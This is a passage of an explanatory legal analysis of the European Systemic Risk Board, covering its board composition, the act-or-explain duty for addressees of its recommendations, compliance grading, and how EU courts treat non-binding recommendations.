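The Council has no veto, and the regulation does not specify how much notice it must receive or how it may react. Article 7(3) forbids member states and EU institutions to try to influence the ESRB's members in their work, yet advance notice would have little purpose if governments could not raise objections. The regulation therefore probably allows the Council to raise concerns with the ESRB, provided the members remain free to disregard them.

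Addressees receive notice only after the board has decided to publish, although they may already have had a chance to comment. Under its rules of procedure, the board may invite them to a meeting before or after it adopts a warning or recommendation, and must take due account of their views. Many addressees also have a representative on the board.

If the board keeps a text confidential, the addressees must keep it secret. Where appropriate, Parliament, the Council and the ESAs must do the same.

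### The dispute over the board's composition

Before the regulation was adopted, Anne Sibert, an economist at Birkbeck College in London, criticised the planned board in *A Systemic Risk Warning System* (January 2010) as a "lumbering army of 61 central bankers and related bureaucrats". She thought that it was too large and too homogeneous, that it lacked independence, and that its members already had enough other work. Her count did not include the four votes that the adopted text gave the advisory committees.

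She proposed a committee of about five people: a macroeconomist, a microeconomist, a financial engineer, a research accountant and a practitioner. They would work full-time, earn high salaries and be visible enough for their careers to depend on their performance.

#### Size

Sibert based her argument about size on research in social psychology. A larger group has more knowledge but more trouble coordinating and sharing information. Its members have less reason to make an effort and worry more about embarrassing themselves. She acknowledged that the best size is an empirical question, but suggested that it may not be much larger than five for a group that solves problems or makes judgements.

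In 2011 Bruegel also doubted that such a large forum could discuss policy in depth, and it expected the Steering Committee to become the ESRB's key body. That would give national members less influence, because they hold 27 of the 37 votes on the General Board but, under the current text, only five of the 14 seats on the Steering Committee, counting the first Vice-Chair.

The ESRB does much of its analysis in smaller groups and in its Secretariat, which partly answers the objection, since the board does not have to work out every problem from the beginning. But the board still has to judge whether a risk is significant, which is the kind of task Sibert had in mind. It has also grown since she wrote, from 61 seats by her count to 73.

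#### Similar backgrounds

Sibert used securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable assets, to show why different kinds of expertise matter. A macroeconomist might see a useful way to spread risk, while a microeconomist would notice that lenders had less reason to monitor their borrowers.

Parliament and the Council gave central banks the leading role because of their expertise and their existing responsibilities for financial stability. According to a question-and-answer text on the original proposal, published by EUbusiness, central banks are especially well placed to analyse how developments in finance affect the wider economy, and many of them also supervise individual firms.

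The adopted regulation brings in outside expertise through the Advisory Scientific Committee, but only its chair and vice-chairs can vote on the Board. If all 37 members vote, the 29 central bankers can adopt a recommendation without anyone else's support. The other eight cannot block one by themselves, since that takes 13 votes.

The 2019 amendment changed this only slightly. The 2010 text, as reproduced by EU Monitor, gave the national votes to the governors alone, while the current text lets some countries send another authority instead. The amendment also added two non-voting members who know a great deal about individual banks, the heads of the ECB's Supervisory Board and the Single Resolution Board.

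#### Judging their own institutions

Sibert was especially opposed to including supervisors and regulators. She argued that the firms they oversee may have too much influence over them, and that these officials are less likely than outsiders to report supervisory failures for which they share the blame. She also thought that career concerns might discourage officials from expressing unusual ideas.

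The problem is structural because many of the ESRB's recommendations ask national authorities to act, and the people voting on them often lead those authorities or work closely with them. A country that is the sole subject of a recommendation has one vote in 37. But national members together hold 27 votes, so they can block a recommendation that concerns every country, which takes 13.

The main legal safeguard is Article 7, which requires members to act impartially and solely in the interest of the EU as a whole. They may not seek or take instructions from governments, EU institutions or anyone else, and they may not hold a position in the financial industry. The 2019 amendment also banned them from holding positions in a member state's central government. This protects the board from finance ministries but not from the interests of its members' own institutions.

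No rule requires members to leave the room or abstain from voting when the board discusses their own country or authority. The board's code of conduct, the *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 March 2011*, defined a conflict of interest in terms of private or personal interests, meaning a possible advantage for members, their families or their friends. That definition does not clearly cover a governor who wants to protect their central bank's reputation.

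The ESRB has a procedure for excluding participants from non-EU countries when the board might discuss the situation of an individual EU member state or financial institution. Any member can request an exclusion anonymously. The governor of Norway's central bank might therefore have to miss a discussion of Sweden's housing market, while the Swedish governor could stay and vote.

The board's record suggests that these conflicts do not stop it from acting. It has warned many of its members' own countries about their housing markets. It also adopted the 2025 recommendation on stablecoins, although the Commission, the EBA and ESMA were all addressees and had votes. These cases do not show how many other warnings members weakened or never proposed, and outsiders would find it hard to learn this because the meetings are confidential.

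#### The case for including people with power

Sibert's committee of five independent experts could have spoken more freely, but it would have had no authority over banks or markets and would have depended entirely on others to act. A governor who helps adopt a recommendation can start applying it at home, at least where the central bank has the necessary powers.

Supervisors also contribute information. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council called their participation essential for complete and accurate knowledge of developments in the financial system. Since the 2019 amendment, Article 8 has also allowed members from national authorities to share ESRB information with other authorities in their own countries that need it for their legal tasks, subject to safeguards and, in some cases, the consent of the authority that supplied it.

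This argument is persuasive for measures that central banks and supervisors control, such as capital buffers. It is weaker for changes in the law, which depend on governments, the Commission and Parliament. The Commission has a seat on the board but reportedly had doubts about the stablecoin recommendation, which suggests that membership does not guarantee agreement.

The two aims might be easier to reconcile if the people who identify a risk were not always the ones who decide how to respond. The Advisory Scientific Committee could provide some of that separation, but under Article 12 it advises at the request of the Chair or the General Board, and under the rules of procedure it needs the board's permission to publish reports.

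Olli Rehn, a member of the General Board and the ESRB's first Vice-Chair, chaired the High-Level Group that carried out the ESRB's most recent review of its own work. The group's 2024 report found that the ESRB was successfully fulfilling its mandate, according to a press release (ESRB, 2024). Two of the report's recommendations covered governance and resources. Most of the group's proposals did not require new legislation, according to the version of the release on the Bank of Spain's website (ESRB, 2024), so the General Board would decide whether to adopt them.

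## The duty to act or explain, and the report to the Council

Once the General Board adopts a recommendation, the addressee must answer it under Article 17 of the ESRB regulation. The article also covers the ESRB's judgement of the answer and the confidential notice it sends if it finds the answer inadequate. The addressee is legally required to answer even though the recommendation itself is not binding, because the European Parliament and Council put the duty to answer in a regulation that is binding and directly applicable in every member state.

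### The addressee's answer

Article 17(1) requires the addressee to tell Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it has done in response to the recommendation, and to "substantiate any inaction". An authority that carries out only part of a recommendation must therefore report on that part and give reasons for leaving out the rest. Where relevant, the ESRB passes the answer on to the ESAs.

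Each recommendation sets the deadline for answering it, and the ESRB's Secretariat supplies templates for the answer. The article itself specifies neither a deadline nor a form.

The 2010 text required the addressee to "provide adequate justification" for inaction, while the newer text requires it to "substantiate" inaction. The change probably matters little, even though the newer verb looks weaker, because the ESRB must still decide under Article 17(2) whether the justification is adequate.

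The 2019 amendment also seems to have extended the duty to the Union itself. The old Article 17 did not include the Union, but the duty now covers every addressee listed in Article 16(2), and the Union is one of them. No article specifies who should answer on its behalf. The Commission would be the obvious candidate, although Parliament and the Council might have as good a claim if the remedy were a new law.

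The Commission's position is clearer. The 2010 version of Article 17 named it as an addressee that must answer. The current version does not, but the last sentence of Article 16(2) mentions the Commission, so the duty almost certainly still applies. The Commission therefore has to answer to Parliament, the Council and the ESRB for the five parts of the 2025 stablecoin recommendation that are addressed to it.

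### How the ESRB grades the answer

The ESRB (2016) described its method for assessing responses in a compliance handbook that predates the 2019 amendment. The Secretariat collects the responses, and a team of staff from the ESRB's member institutions examines them, with at least two assessors for each addressee. The team first looks for gaps and inconsistencies, then sets a standard for each part of the recommendation and grades each addressee against it. Addressees with middling or poor grades can explain themselves further, which may raise their grade. After a consistency check, the team sends its report to the Advisory Technical Committee for comments and then to the General Board, which approves it at a meeting or in writing. An addressee that still disagrees may ask the ESRB to add an annex recording its objection.

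The team gives each part of the recommendation one of seven grades, each with a score. It then calculates a weighted average of the scores and converts it into an overall grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Score for one part | Range for the overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | The addressee meets all the requirements | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Largely compliant | Only negligible requirements remain | 0.75 | 0.65 to below 0.9 |
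| Partially compliant | The addressee meets the most important requirements, with some deficiencies | 0.5 | 0.4 to below 0.65 |
| Materially non-compliant | The addressee meets some requirements, with a significant deficiency | 0.25 | 0.15 to below 0.4 |
| Non-compliant | The addressee meets almost none of the requirements | 0 | Below 0.15 |
| Inaction sufficiently explained | The explanation is complete and well reasoned | 1 | 0.65 to 1 |
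| Inaction insufficiently explained | The explanation does not justify the inaction | 0 | Below 0.65 |

The ESRB gives a good explanation for not acting the same score as full compliance. An addressee might, for example, show that the risk does not affect its country.

The handbook includes a worked example with three recommendations, A, B and C, weighted at 50%, 25% and 25%. The addressee scores 0.875 on A, 0.57 on B and 0.8125 on C, which gives a weighted average of 0.78. Its overall grade is "largely compliant", although it is materially non-compliant with one of the three parts of B.

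Averaging can hide larger failures than this. With the same weights, an addressee that fully carried out A and B but ignored C without a good reason would score 0.75 and still be graded "largely compliant". The full report gives the grade for each part, so the General Board would know about the failure, but anyone who looked only at the overall grade could miss it.

Ideally, the team of assessors includes people who helped draft the recommendation. They know what it was meant to achieve, but they may also have an interest in showing that it worked. Assessors are not allowed to grade their own country or institution. The General Board has no equivalent rule, so a governor can vote on a report that grades their own central bank.

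The assessment team relies mainly on what addressees report about themselves, although it may use other sources. An addressee that answers late risks a lower grade or a finding of non-compliance, because the team may not be able to make an informed assessment in time. Only the General Board can extend the deadline.

### When an answer is inadequate

Article 17(2) allows an adverse finding if the ESRB decides that the addressee has not followed the recommendation "or" that it has failed to give adequate reasons for its inaction. Read literally, this would allow an adverse finding even against an authority that had an excellent reason for not acting.

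The rules of procedure support the opposite reading. Article 20(2) of the Danish edition, the ESRB's *Afgørelse af Det Europæiske Udvalg for Systemiske Risici af 20. januar 2011* (2011), joins the two conditions with "and". Under that wording, an adequate explanation protects an addressee that has not acted.

The regulation takes precedence over the ESRB's internal rules, but "and" fits the purpose of the mechanism better. If an addressee could explain its inaction adequately and still receive an adverse finding, it would have little reason to explain. The recitals of the 2010 text also describe a single test, which is whether the ESRB considers the addressee's reaction inadequate. The grading system likewise gives a sufficient explanation the top score.

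Partial action is harder to classify. According to the handbook, the General Board informs the Council if an addressee implements a recommendation "only partially". This could refer to the overall grade "partially compliant", or it could cover any addressee that left out part of the recommendation. The addressee in the example above that ignored C would escape an adverse notice only on the first reading.

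#### The majority needed

An adverse finding appears to need only a simple majority of the voting members present, which is the general rule in Article 10(2). The two-thirds rule in Article 10(3) applies only to adopting a recommendation or publishing a warning or recommendation.

The rules of procedure do not change this result. Article 20(2) assigns the decision to the General Board without setting a special majority. The article was the same in another Danish edition of the ESRB (2011) rules, consolidated to April 2017, and the ESRB did not change it when it amended the rules in 2020 and June 2025.

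A finding about a recommendation appears to need only a simple majority, though one could argue that it should need the same majority as the recommendation itself. Article 10(3) is worded as an exception to the general rule, and nothing in it suggests that it extends to later decisions. The recitals also describe a simple majority as the normal basis for decisions when the board cannot reach consensus.

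The threshold for an adverse finding on an addressee's response is the same as for a confidential warning. At a full meeting, that is 19 votes, fewer than the 25 needed to make the recommendation.

Abstentions have the opposite effect, because on a literal reading they count against a finding, as they do against a confidential warning. At a full meeting, 19 members can stop a finding by abstaining or voting against it. The 27 national members could easily do this if the finding concerned most of their countries, but a single country under criticism would need to persuade others.

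The Chair's casting vote also applies, so if the board split evenly over whether the ECB had given an adequate answer about its supervisory work, the President of the ECB would decide as Chair.

### What Parliament gained in 2019

The 2019 amendment left the basic sequence of Article 17 unchanged but gave Parliament a larger place in it.

| Step | 2010 text | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the addressee's answer | ESRB and Council | Parliament, Council, Commission and ESRB |
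| Who receives an adverse finding | Addressees, Council and, where relevant, the ESA concerned | Addressees, Parliament, Council and the relevant ESAs |
| Who may invite the Chair to present the finding | Parliament, if the recommendation is public | No change |
| Who may ask to join an exchange of views | Addressees | No change |

Under the old text, Parliament could invite the Chair to present an adverse finding on a public recommendation, but Article 17 did not require the ESRB to tell Parliament that the finding existed. Parliament could learn of it from a published report or by asking. Parliament now receives both the addressee's answer and the ESRB's finding, so it can compare them before deciding whether to invite the Chair.

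This meets one of the demands that Parliament's economic affairs committee made in 2010, but not its demand to question the addressee. Article 17(3) still allows only the addressee to ask to take part. It gives Parliament no right to summon a national supervisor or finance minister, and it does not specify who decides whether to grant an addressee's request.

Article 17(3) does not apply to confidential recommendations. Parliament can raise these in the closed discussions that the ESRB's Chair holds at least twice a year with the chair and vice-chairs of Parliament's economic affairs committee. Since 2019 the ESRB has also had to reply without undue delay to questions from Parliament or the Council.

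The Commission receives addressees' answers but is not on the list of bodies to be informed of adverse findings. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Commission votes on the General Board and can help make the finding.

#### How confidential the finding is

Article 17(2) requires the ESRB to send its finding under strict confidentiality rules. But if the recommendation is public, the ESRB publishes a summary of its compliance report on its website and includes the assessment in its annual report. In the handbook, the ESRB says it seeks compliance through peer pressure and public reporting, since it has no formal enforcement powers.

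The two practices are compatible if the confidentiality of a finding depends on whether the recommendation is public. Publishing an adverse finding on a secret recommendation would reveal the recommendation, so the finding must stay secret too. There is less to protect when the recommendation is public, though the answers may contain sensitive information about individual firms or countries.

The regulation does not set out a separate procedure for publishing a compliance report. It requires a two-thirds majority and advance notice to the Council for publishing warnings and recommendations. The General Board can therefore probably publish poor compliance grades by a simple majority.

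### What the Council has to do with the report

Besides its copy of the recommendation and any advance notice of publication, the Council receives the addressees' answers and any adverse finding.

The ESRB goes further than the regulation requires. Under the handbook, the Secretariat sends the Council the official answers along with the compliance reports, whatever the grades. The ESRB may also pass the results to the finance ministers in the Council and to the Economic and Financial Committee.

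The "act or explain" duty applies only to the addressee, and the regulation does not require the Council to discuss an adverse finding, ask the addressee to reconsider or give reasons for doing nothing. The regulation also provides no sanction for an addressee that rejects a recommendation and explains itself badly.

Article 17 sets out no next step comparable to the one in the emergency procedure, where the Council is expected to assess whether to declare an emergency. The recitals refer to "the Council's discussions" of warnings and recommendations, which suggests that the legislators expected governments to talk about them, but they did not make this a duty.

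The Council can still follow up by putting questions to the ESRB, which must answer them, or by inviting it to examine a specific issue. Ministers can also press one another directly. But the governments in the Council may be addressees, or may be responsible for the laws that a recommendation is meant to change. Ministers who expect a poor grade have some reason to go easy on a colleague who has received one.

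If the General Board remains dissatisfied, the ESRB can fully reassess the addressee, survey how effective the recommendation has been, or ask for an update on new measures. New risks can also justify a reassessment. The ESRB can therefore keep following up on the same failure, but it cannot make the addressee correct it.

### The separate duty of the ESAs

The ESAs have an additional duty under Article 36 of the regulations that established them. When the ESRB addresses a warning or recommendation to an ESA, the ESA's Board of Supervisors must consider what it means for the ESA's work. The ESA must then decide what action to take within its powers. If it does not act on a recommendation, it must explain to the ESRB why not.

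Much of this overlaps with Article 17, but Article 36 adds a discussion inside the ESA. The heads of the national supervisory authorities are voting members of the Board of Supervisors, so an ESA's staff cannot set a recommendation aside alone. The duty to consider the ESRB's views also covers warnings, which Article 17 does not mention.

Article 36 also applies when the ESRB addresses a warning or recommendation to a national supervisor. The ESA should use its powers, where appropriate, to ensure a timely follow-up. A supervisor that does not intend to follow a recommendation must discuss its reasons with its peers on the Board of Supervisors and take their views into account when it reports on its response.

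Both articles apply to the stablecoin recommendation. Under Article 17, the EBA and ESMA must act on the parts addressed to them or explain why they haven't, and under Article 36, their Boards of Supervisors must consider those parts. A national supervisor may instead be responsible for Recommendations H and I. If that supervisor decided not to ask an issuer for proof that its banks could transfer funds promptly, it would have to discuss the decision with the relevant ESA's board.

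### The dividend recommendation of 2020

Recommendation ESRB/2020/7 shows how the duty works when the authorities that must respond have few binding powers. The ESRB adopted it early in the COVID-19 pandemic to discourage financial firms from paying out money they might need to absorb losses.

The ECB had already recommended on 27 March 2020 that banks pay no dividends until at least 1 October. The ESRB explained in *System-wide restraints on dividend payments, share buybacks and other pay-outs* (2020) that it wanted a more uniform approach across single market countries and parts of the financial sector.

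The General Board adopted its recommendation on 27 May. It covered institutions including banks, certain investment firms and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of financial trades. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ESRB wanted them to wait until at least 1 January 2021 before paying dividends, buying back ordinary shares, or promising variable pay to staff whose decisions materially affect the firm's risks. This applied if the payments would reduce the quantity or quality of the firm's own funds, the capital available to cover losses.

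#### The Council's reaction before publication

The text reached the Council quickly. The Austrian Parliament's database of EU documents lists the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB/2020/7) of 27 May 2020* (2020) as a Council document created on 28 May. A second Council document, dated 2 June, concerns a "reaction to publication" of this recommendation and two others. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page shows three entries for 8 June.

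These dates fit the advance notice that Article 18 requires before publication. The Council had less than two weeks. The Council's document of 2 June comes from that stage, before the addressees had to answer, and is not a response to an adverse finding under Article 17.

#### Two layers of advice

The addressees were public authorities, and the ESRB wanted them to influence the firms they supervised. But the EU's common banking rules had no specific tool for imposing binding system-wide restrictions on distributions, as the ECB explained in a June 2021 bulletin. Most national authorities had softer powers, such as issuing recommendations to firms. The ECB attributed the effect of recommendations such as the ESRB's to moral suasion and the act-or-explain mechanism.

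The ESRB recommended that an authority restrain payouts, and the authority might in turn recommend that banks do so, which would make the advice non-binding at both levels. Article 17 required the authority to report on its response, but did not require the banks to answer the ESRB.

An authority might do everything within its powers and still fail to persuade every bank to stop paying dividends. The ESRB allows its assessors to take an authority's legal powers into account, so a good compliance grade would not necessarily mean that all the banks had stopped. But under the handbook, assessors also evaluate how far addressees have reduced the underlying risk, which could count against that authority. Criteria written into the recommendation can settle in advance how much weight each consideration gets.

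#### How authorities passed it on

The recommendation appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June. Belgium's central bank, NBB (2020), attached the official English text to a communication dated 30 July. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Acknowledge European Systemic Risk Board Recommendation on Financial Institution Distributions* (2020) reports that the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority publicly acknowledged the recommendation and noted that it applied to UK authorities during the transition period after Brexit.

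A public acknowledgement does not fulfil the duty to act or explain. The 2019 amendment was already in force, so each authority had to tell Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB what it had done. If an authority had only forwarded the text to its banks, it would have had to show that this was an adequate response or explain why it had done no more.

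## What legal force a recommendation has in court

Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), regulations, directives and decisions are binding in different ways, but recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force". An authority therefore does not break the law by rejecting the advice in an ESRB recommendation.

An authority that fails to reply breaks the law, because the duty to act or explain comes from a regulation, and Article 288 makes regulations binding. If the ESRB recommends that a supervisor limit mortgage lending, the supervisor may refuse, but it must report its refusal and give reasons.

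A non-binding text can still have legal effects. Hubkova argues in *The national life of ESA guidelines* that the inclusion of recommendations in Article 288 shows that they are legal acts and can affect the legal position of their addressees or others. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has determined those effects mainly in cases about the Commission and the EBA.

### What national courts must do with a recommendation

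Salvatore Grimaldi sued Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund in the Brussels labour tribunal. In the 1960s the Commission had issued two recommendations on occupational diseases, one of which proposed a common European list. The tribunal asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on what effect the recommendations had. In this procedure, a national court pauses a case to ask about the meaning or validity of EU law.

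In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice held that recommendations cannot create rights that individuals can rely on in a national court. But national courts are "bound to take them into consideration" when deciding disputes, especially if a recommendation helps interpret the national measures that implement it, or supplements binding EU rules.

The Court did not explain how much weight a judge must give a recommendation. In a 2016 telecoms case, *Koninklijke KPN*, it held that a national court could depart from a Commission recommendation only for reasons related to the facts of the individual case. It is unclear whether this stricter standard applies to other kinds of recommendation.

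#### The ESRB in a consumer case

The Court of Justice used an ESRB recommendation in this way in *Ruxandra Paula Andriciuc and Others v Banca Românească SA* (2017), a dispute between a Romanian bank and its customers. The recommendation, *Lending in foreign currencies* (2011), responded to the risks of loans in a currency other than the borrower's own.

The borrowers had to repay their loans in the foreign currency they had borrowed, so they bore all the exchange-rate risk. According to EUR-Lex's *ECJ judgment on adequate information for loans in a foreign currency*, they argued that terms like this were unfair, and the court of appeal in Oradea asked for an interpretation of the EU directive on unfair contract terms.

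The judges had to decide what a bank must tell borrowers for such a term to be transparent. They cited the ESRB's recommendation that financial institutions give borrowers enough information to make well-informed and prudent decisions. They then held that a bank must make clear that a fall in the borrower's home currency could make the loan hard to repay, and must set out the possible changes in the exchange rate. The Court cited the same recommendation in a judgment of 20 September 2018 on similar loans.

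The ESRB cannot address recommendations to banks, but its recommendation helped define what banks owed their customers. The obligation came from the directive, and the judges might have reached the same result without the ESRB. Still, the recommendation helped them interpret a binding rule, which is the effect described in *Grimaldi*.

### Why nobody can sue to annul a genuine recommendation

Article 263 TFEU allows member states, EU institutions and, under stricter conditions, individuals and companies to ask the EU courts to annul an EU act. Belgium tried to use it against a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting consumers who gamble online. Belgium argued that the recommendation was a "hidden directive" that harmonised national gambling rules, and that its Dutch and German versions used more mandatory wording.

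The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case without examining whether the recommendation was lawful. Belgium appealed to the Court of Justice and lost. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) in *Belgium v Commission*, the Court of Justice explained that the treaty gives institutions a power "to exhort and to persuade", separate from their power to adopt binding acts. Article 263 expressly excludes recommendations from judicial review, even when a claimant alleges a breach of EU principles.

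The judges allowed an exception for an act that is a recommendation only in name. A court identifies such an act by examining its content, its context and the powers of the institution that adopted it.

An email can count as a binding act under this approach. PwC Legal describes a dispute in which the ECB called an email to the bank Santander "purely informational". The General Court disagreed, because the email gave the ECB's definitive position on how capital rules applied to the bank and increased the risk of enforcement if the bank did not comply. An ESRB recommendation is unlikely to qualify on these grounds, because the ESRB cannot enforce its advice.

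#### The test the Court did not adopt

In *Belgium v Commission*, Advocate General Michal Bobek gave the judges an independent opinion before they decided the case. He proposed allowing challenges under Article 263 to acts that addressees could reasonably see as setting rules of behaviour (Bobek, 2017).

*EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* (Arnull, 2018) summarises the three factors in Bobek's test. The first is whether the act looks like a finished legal text, for instance with numbered sections and publication in the Official Journal. The second is how precise its "obligations" are and what it aims to achieve. The third is whether it has mechanisms to encourage compliance, such as reporting, monitoring and public naming and shaming.

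Many ESRB recommendations would probably pass this test. They have numbered sections, specific requests and deadlines, and the ESRB grades the responses and publishes summaries of its findings. The Court, however, asked only whether an act is intended to have binding legal effects.

### How national courts can open the way to a review

The Court confirmed in *Belgium v Commission* that it can give preliminary rulings under Article 267 TFEU on the validity of all acts of the EU institutions, including recommendations. It applied this to acts of the European Banking Authority twice in 2021.

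#### BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka

In 2014 the Bulgarian National Bank put Corporate Commercial Bank under special supervision and suspended its payments. The European Banking Authority's *Recommendation to the Bulgarian National Bank and the Bulgarian Deposit Insurance Fund* (2014) called for depositors to have access to their protected deposits by 21 October that year. A depositor known as BT later sought damages in a Sofia court.

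FRA's *CJEU Case C-501/18 / Judgment* (2021), a record kept by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, reports that the national court had to take the EBA's recommendation into consideration. The Court also held that people harmed by the breach of EU law that the EBA had identified could rely on the recommendation to help establish the state's liability, even though it was not addressed to them.

But the Court also declared part of the recommendation invalid. The EBA had treated the central bank's decision to suspend payments as a formal finding that deposits were unavailable, whereas the Court's earlier case law required the competent national authority to make that finding explicitly. Hubkova (2021) points out that the ruling invalidated the EBA's finding of a breach but not the steps it had recommended.

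The ruling on damages probably has little relevance to the ESRB. The EBA had acted under a special procedure for breaches of EU law, whereas an ESRB recommendation normally identifies a risk. A depositor could not prove that a supervisor acted unlawfully merely by showing that it ignored the ESRB's advice.

#### Fédération bancaire française

In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. The French banking supervisor announced in 2017 that it complied with them and that they applied to the institutions it supervised. The French Banking Federation asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers.

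The Conseil d'État referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held in *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) that nobody could bring an action to annul the guidelines. National authorities had to make every effort to comply and had to give reasons if they did not, but they remained free to depart from the guidelines. The duty to give reasons therefore did not make the guidelines binding.

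The Court of Justice could still review the guidelines through a preliminary ruling. EU law did not require the federation to show that the guidelines were of "direct and individual concern" to it, a condition that often prevents private parties from suing under Article 263. It was enough that the question of validity arose in a genuine dispute, although national law could set its own conditions for bringing a case.

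The Court also insisted on a "stringent" review, even though the guidelines were not binding. The legislature had precisely defined the EBA's power to issue guidelines, and letting the EBA exceed it could upset the division of powers between EU bodies. The Court still upheld the guidelines, against the advice of its Advocate General, who thought the underlying laws dealt with how banks govern themselves rather than how they design products.

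### Who could challenge an ESRB recommendation

No court appears to have ruled on the validity of an ESRB act, so the legal force of a recommendation has to be inferred from the rulings on the Commission and the EBA.

#### An addressee

A government or supervisor that wanted a recommendation annulled could argue that Article 263 does not expressly exclude ESRB recommendations from review. The sentence that excludes recommendations names the Council, the Commission and the ECB, but not the ESRB. A separate sentence covers acts of "bodies, offices or agencies" that are intended to have legal effects on third parties, and it does not mention recommendations.

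This argument would probably fail, because the EBA is also a separate EU body and the Court still required its guidelines to have binding effects. The Court's reasoning about the duty to give reasons also closely fits the ESRB, since an addressee that may explain its inaction is not bound to act.

An addressee would find it just as hard to get a court to annul an ESRB finding that its explanation was inadequate, because the finding may be embarrassing but does not oblige the addressee to do anything more. The preliminary ruling procedure would also not be much help to an authority that refused to follow a recommendation, because there might be no national dispute in which to raise the question.

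#### A bank

A bank would be in a better position if its supervisor acted on the recommendation. It could then challenge the supervisor's measure in a national court and argue that the ESRB had exceeded its powers. It could also ask the judges to refer that question to the EU Court of Justice, because national courts cannot declare an EU act invalid.

A bank might, for example, contest the Luxembourg circular *Lending in foreign currencies*. In it, the country's financial supervisor, the CSSF, told banks and other lenders how it was implementing the ESRB's 2011 recommendation. Whether a bank could challenge the circular would depend on Luxembourg law.

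Even a successful challenge to the recommendation might not help the bank. The CSSF presented its circular as specifying how to apply a 1993 national law that required lenders to manage their risks. A court could find the ESRB's recommendation invalid and still decide that national law was a sufficient basis for the circular.

The grounds for a challenge would also be limited. Since the General Board has wide discretion over which risks are significant, the Court might review that judgement less strictly than it reviewed the EBA's powers. A bank would have a stronger case if the ESRB had broken a clear rule, for instance by adopting a recommendation without the required majority, but the bank might never learn of this because the vote is confidential.

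If an EU body responded to a recommendation with a binding decision, the affected firm could challenge that decision in the EU courts. A stablecoin issuer might do this if the EBA ordered it to supply the data mentioned in the ESRB's 2025 recommendation.

### Who could enforce the duty to reply

The regulation does not specify how to enforce the duty to reply. The most plausible route against a member state or a national authority is an infringement case. Under Article 258 TFEU, the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to meet its obligations under EU law, and Article 259 allows another member state to do the same. The Commission chooses which cases to bring, and it may be reluctant to sue over a missing reply.

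If an EU institution or body failed to reply, a member state or another institution could try suing it for failure to act under Article 265. It is uncertain whether the Court would treat a missing reply as an omission covered by that article.

The ESRB probably could not sue to enforce the duty to reply, because it has no legal personality and the treaty does not list it among the institutions entitled to bring such cases. A private party would also struggle, because the addressee owes its reply to EU bodies and nothing in the regulation suggests that a bank or a depositor has a right to it.

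A court could easily establish that an addressee had not replied. Ruling that the addressee's reasons were inadequate would be harder, because the regulation leaves that judgement to the ESRB. Legal action is therefore more likely to make an addressee give an explanation than to ensure that the explanation is good.

### Whether soft law escapes judicial control

Arnull called the outcome of *Belgium v Commission* "patently inconsistent". Nobody can seek to annul a recommendation, because it is not binding, yet national courts must take it into consideration. Bobek had urged the judges, if they rejected his test, to be consistent by accepting that recommendations have no legal effects at all and making clear that national courts are free to ignore them.

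Arnull also worried that the Commission could use recommendations to avoid the legislative process, in which Parliament and the Council might amend its proposals. This concern is weaker for the ESRB, which cannot propose legislation and gets its power to make recommendations from Parliament and the Council. But the Romanian loan case shows that the inconsistency remains. A bank can face a stricter reading of its obligations partly because of an ESRB recommendation that it could not have asked the EU courts to annul.

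The two rulings of 2021 are the best evidence that courts can control soft law. In one, the Court declared part of an EBA recommendation invalid. In the other, it strictly reviewed EBA guidelines at the request of a trade association. This route also has a practical advantage, because judges can assess soft law in a real dispute rather than in the abstract.

But this route depends on national courts referring cases. Gentile's *Ensuring Effective Judicial Review of EU Soft Law* (2020) argued that preliminary rulings offer only limited protection and that the EU courts should interpret Article 263 more generously. A later French case supports her concern. According to Quelhas's *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*, the French Banking Federation challenged EBA guidelines again, and this time the Conseil d'État did not refer the case to the Court of Justice.

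When a supervisor turns an ESRB recommendation into a measure that a bank can challenge, the bank may be able to test the recommendation in court. If the recommendation is confidential, or the supervisor applies it through informal pressure that national courts will not review, the bank may have to change its behaviour without ever having that opportunity.

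## Is a duty to give reasons strong enough? Two views of the ESRB's powers

An authority that rejects an ESRB recommendation must explain why, and it may get a bad grade if the explanation is poor, but the ESRB cannot make it comply. The European Commission and the ESRB itself have concluded more than once that this arrangement works. Even before the ESRB opened in January 2011, others doubted that a body without binding powers would have much effect.

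### The case for soft powers

In *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?* (2011), law professors Ferran (Cambridge) and Alexander (Zurich) defended the ESRB's design before the board had a record to judge. Their research received funding from the ECB. They argued that the ESRB could act with authority without formal powers, although they also saw serious risks in the design.

One advantage of advice is that it can come earlier than an order. Ferran and Alexander pointed out that experts do not agree on how to define or measure systemic risk, or on which rules would reduce it. A body that gives orders needs a legal test for when it may do so, and it may have to defend its judgement in court. The ESRB only has to persuade enough of its own members that a risk is significant.

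Advice can also reach more authorities than binding orders could. In the first official review of the ESRB, *On the mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* (2014), the European Commission said that non-binding instruments let the ESRB deal freely with any public authority involved in finance. For example, it is hard to imagine the EU giving a single body the power to command all the addressees of the 2025 stablecoin recommendation.

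#### Why an addressee might care

Ferran and Alexander looked for evidence in international finance, where few institutions can give orders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of central banks, supervisors and finance ministries, listed twelve key standards for sound financial systems, all of them soft law. Countries have reason to follow such standards because the IMF and the World Bank assess their compliance and report the results. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, take turns evaluating one another.

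Ferran and Alexander pointed out that the ESRB has more legal support than these bodies, including the duty to act or explain and the ESAs' duty to help with follow-up. They also thought that refusing an ESRB request for information could breach EU law. They therefore disagreed that the ESRB's effectiveness would depend entirely on its credibility.

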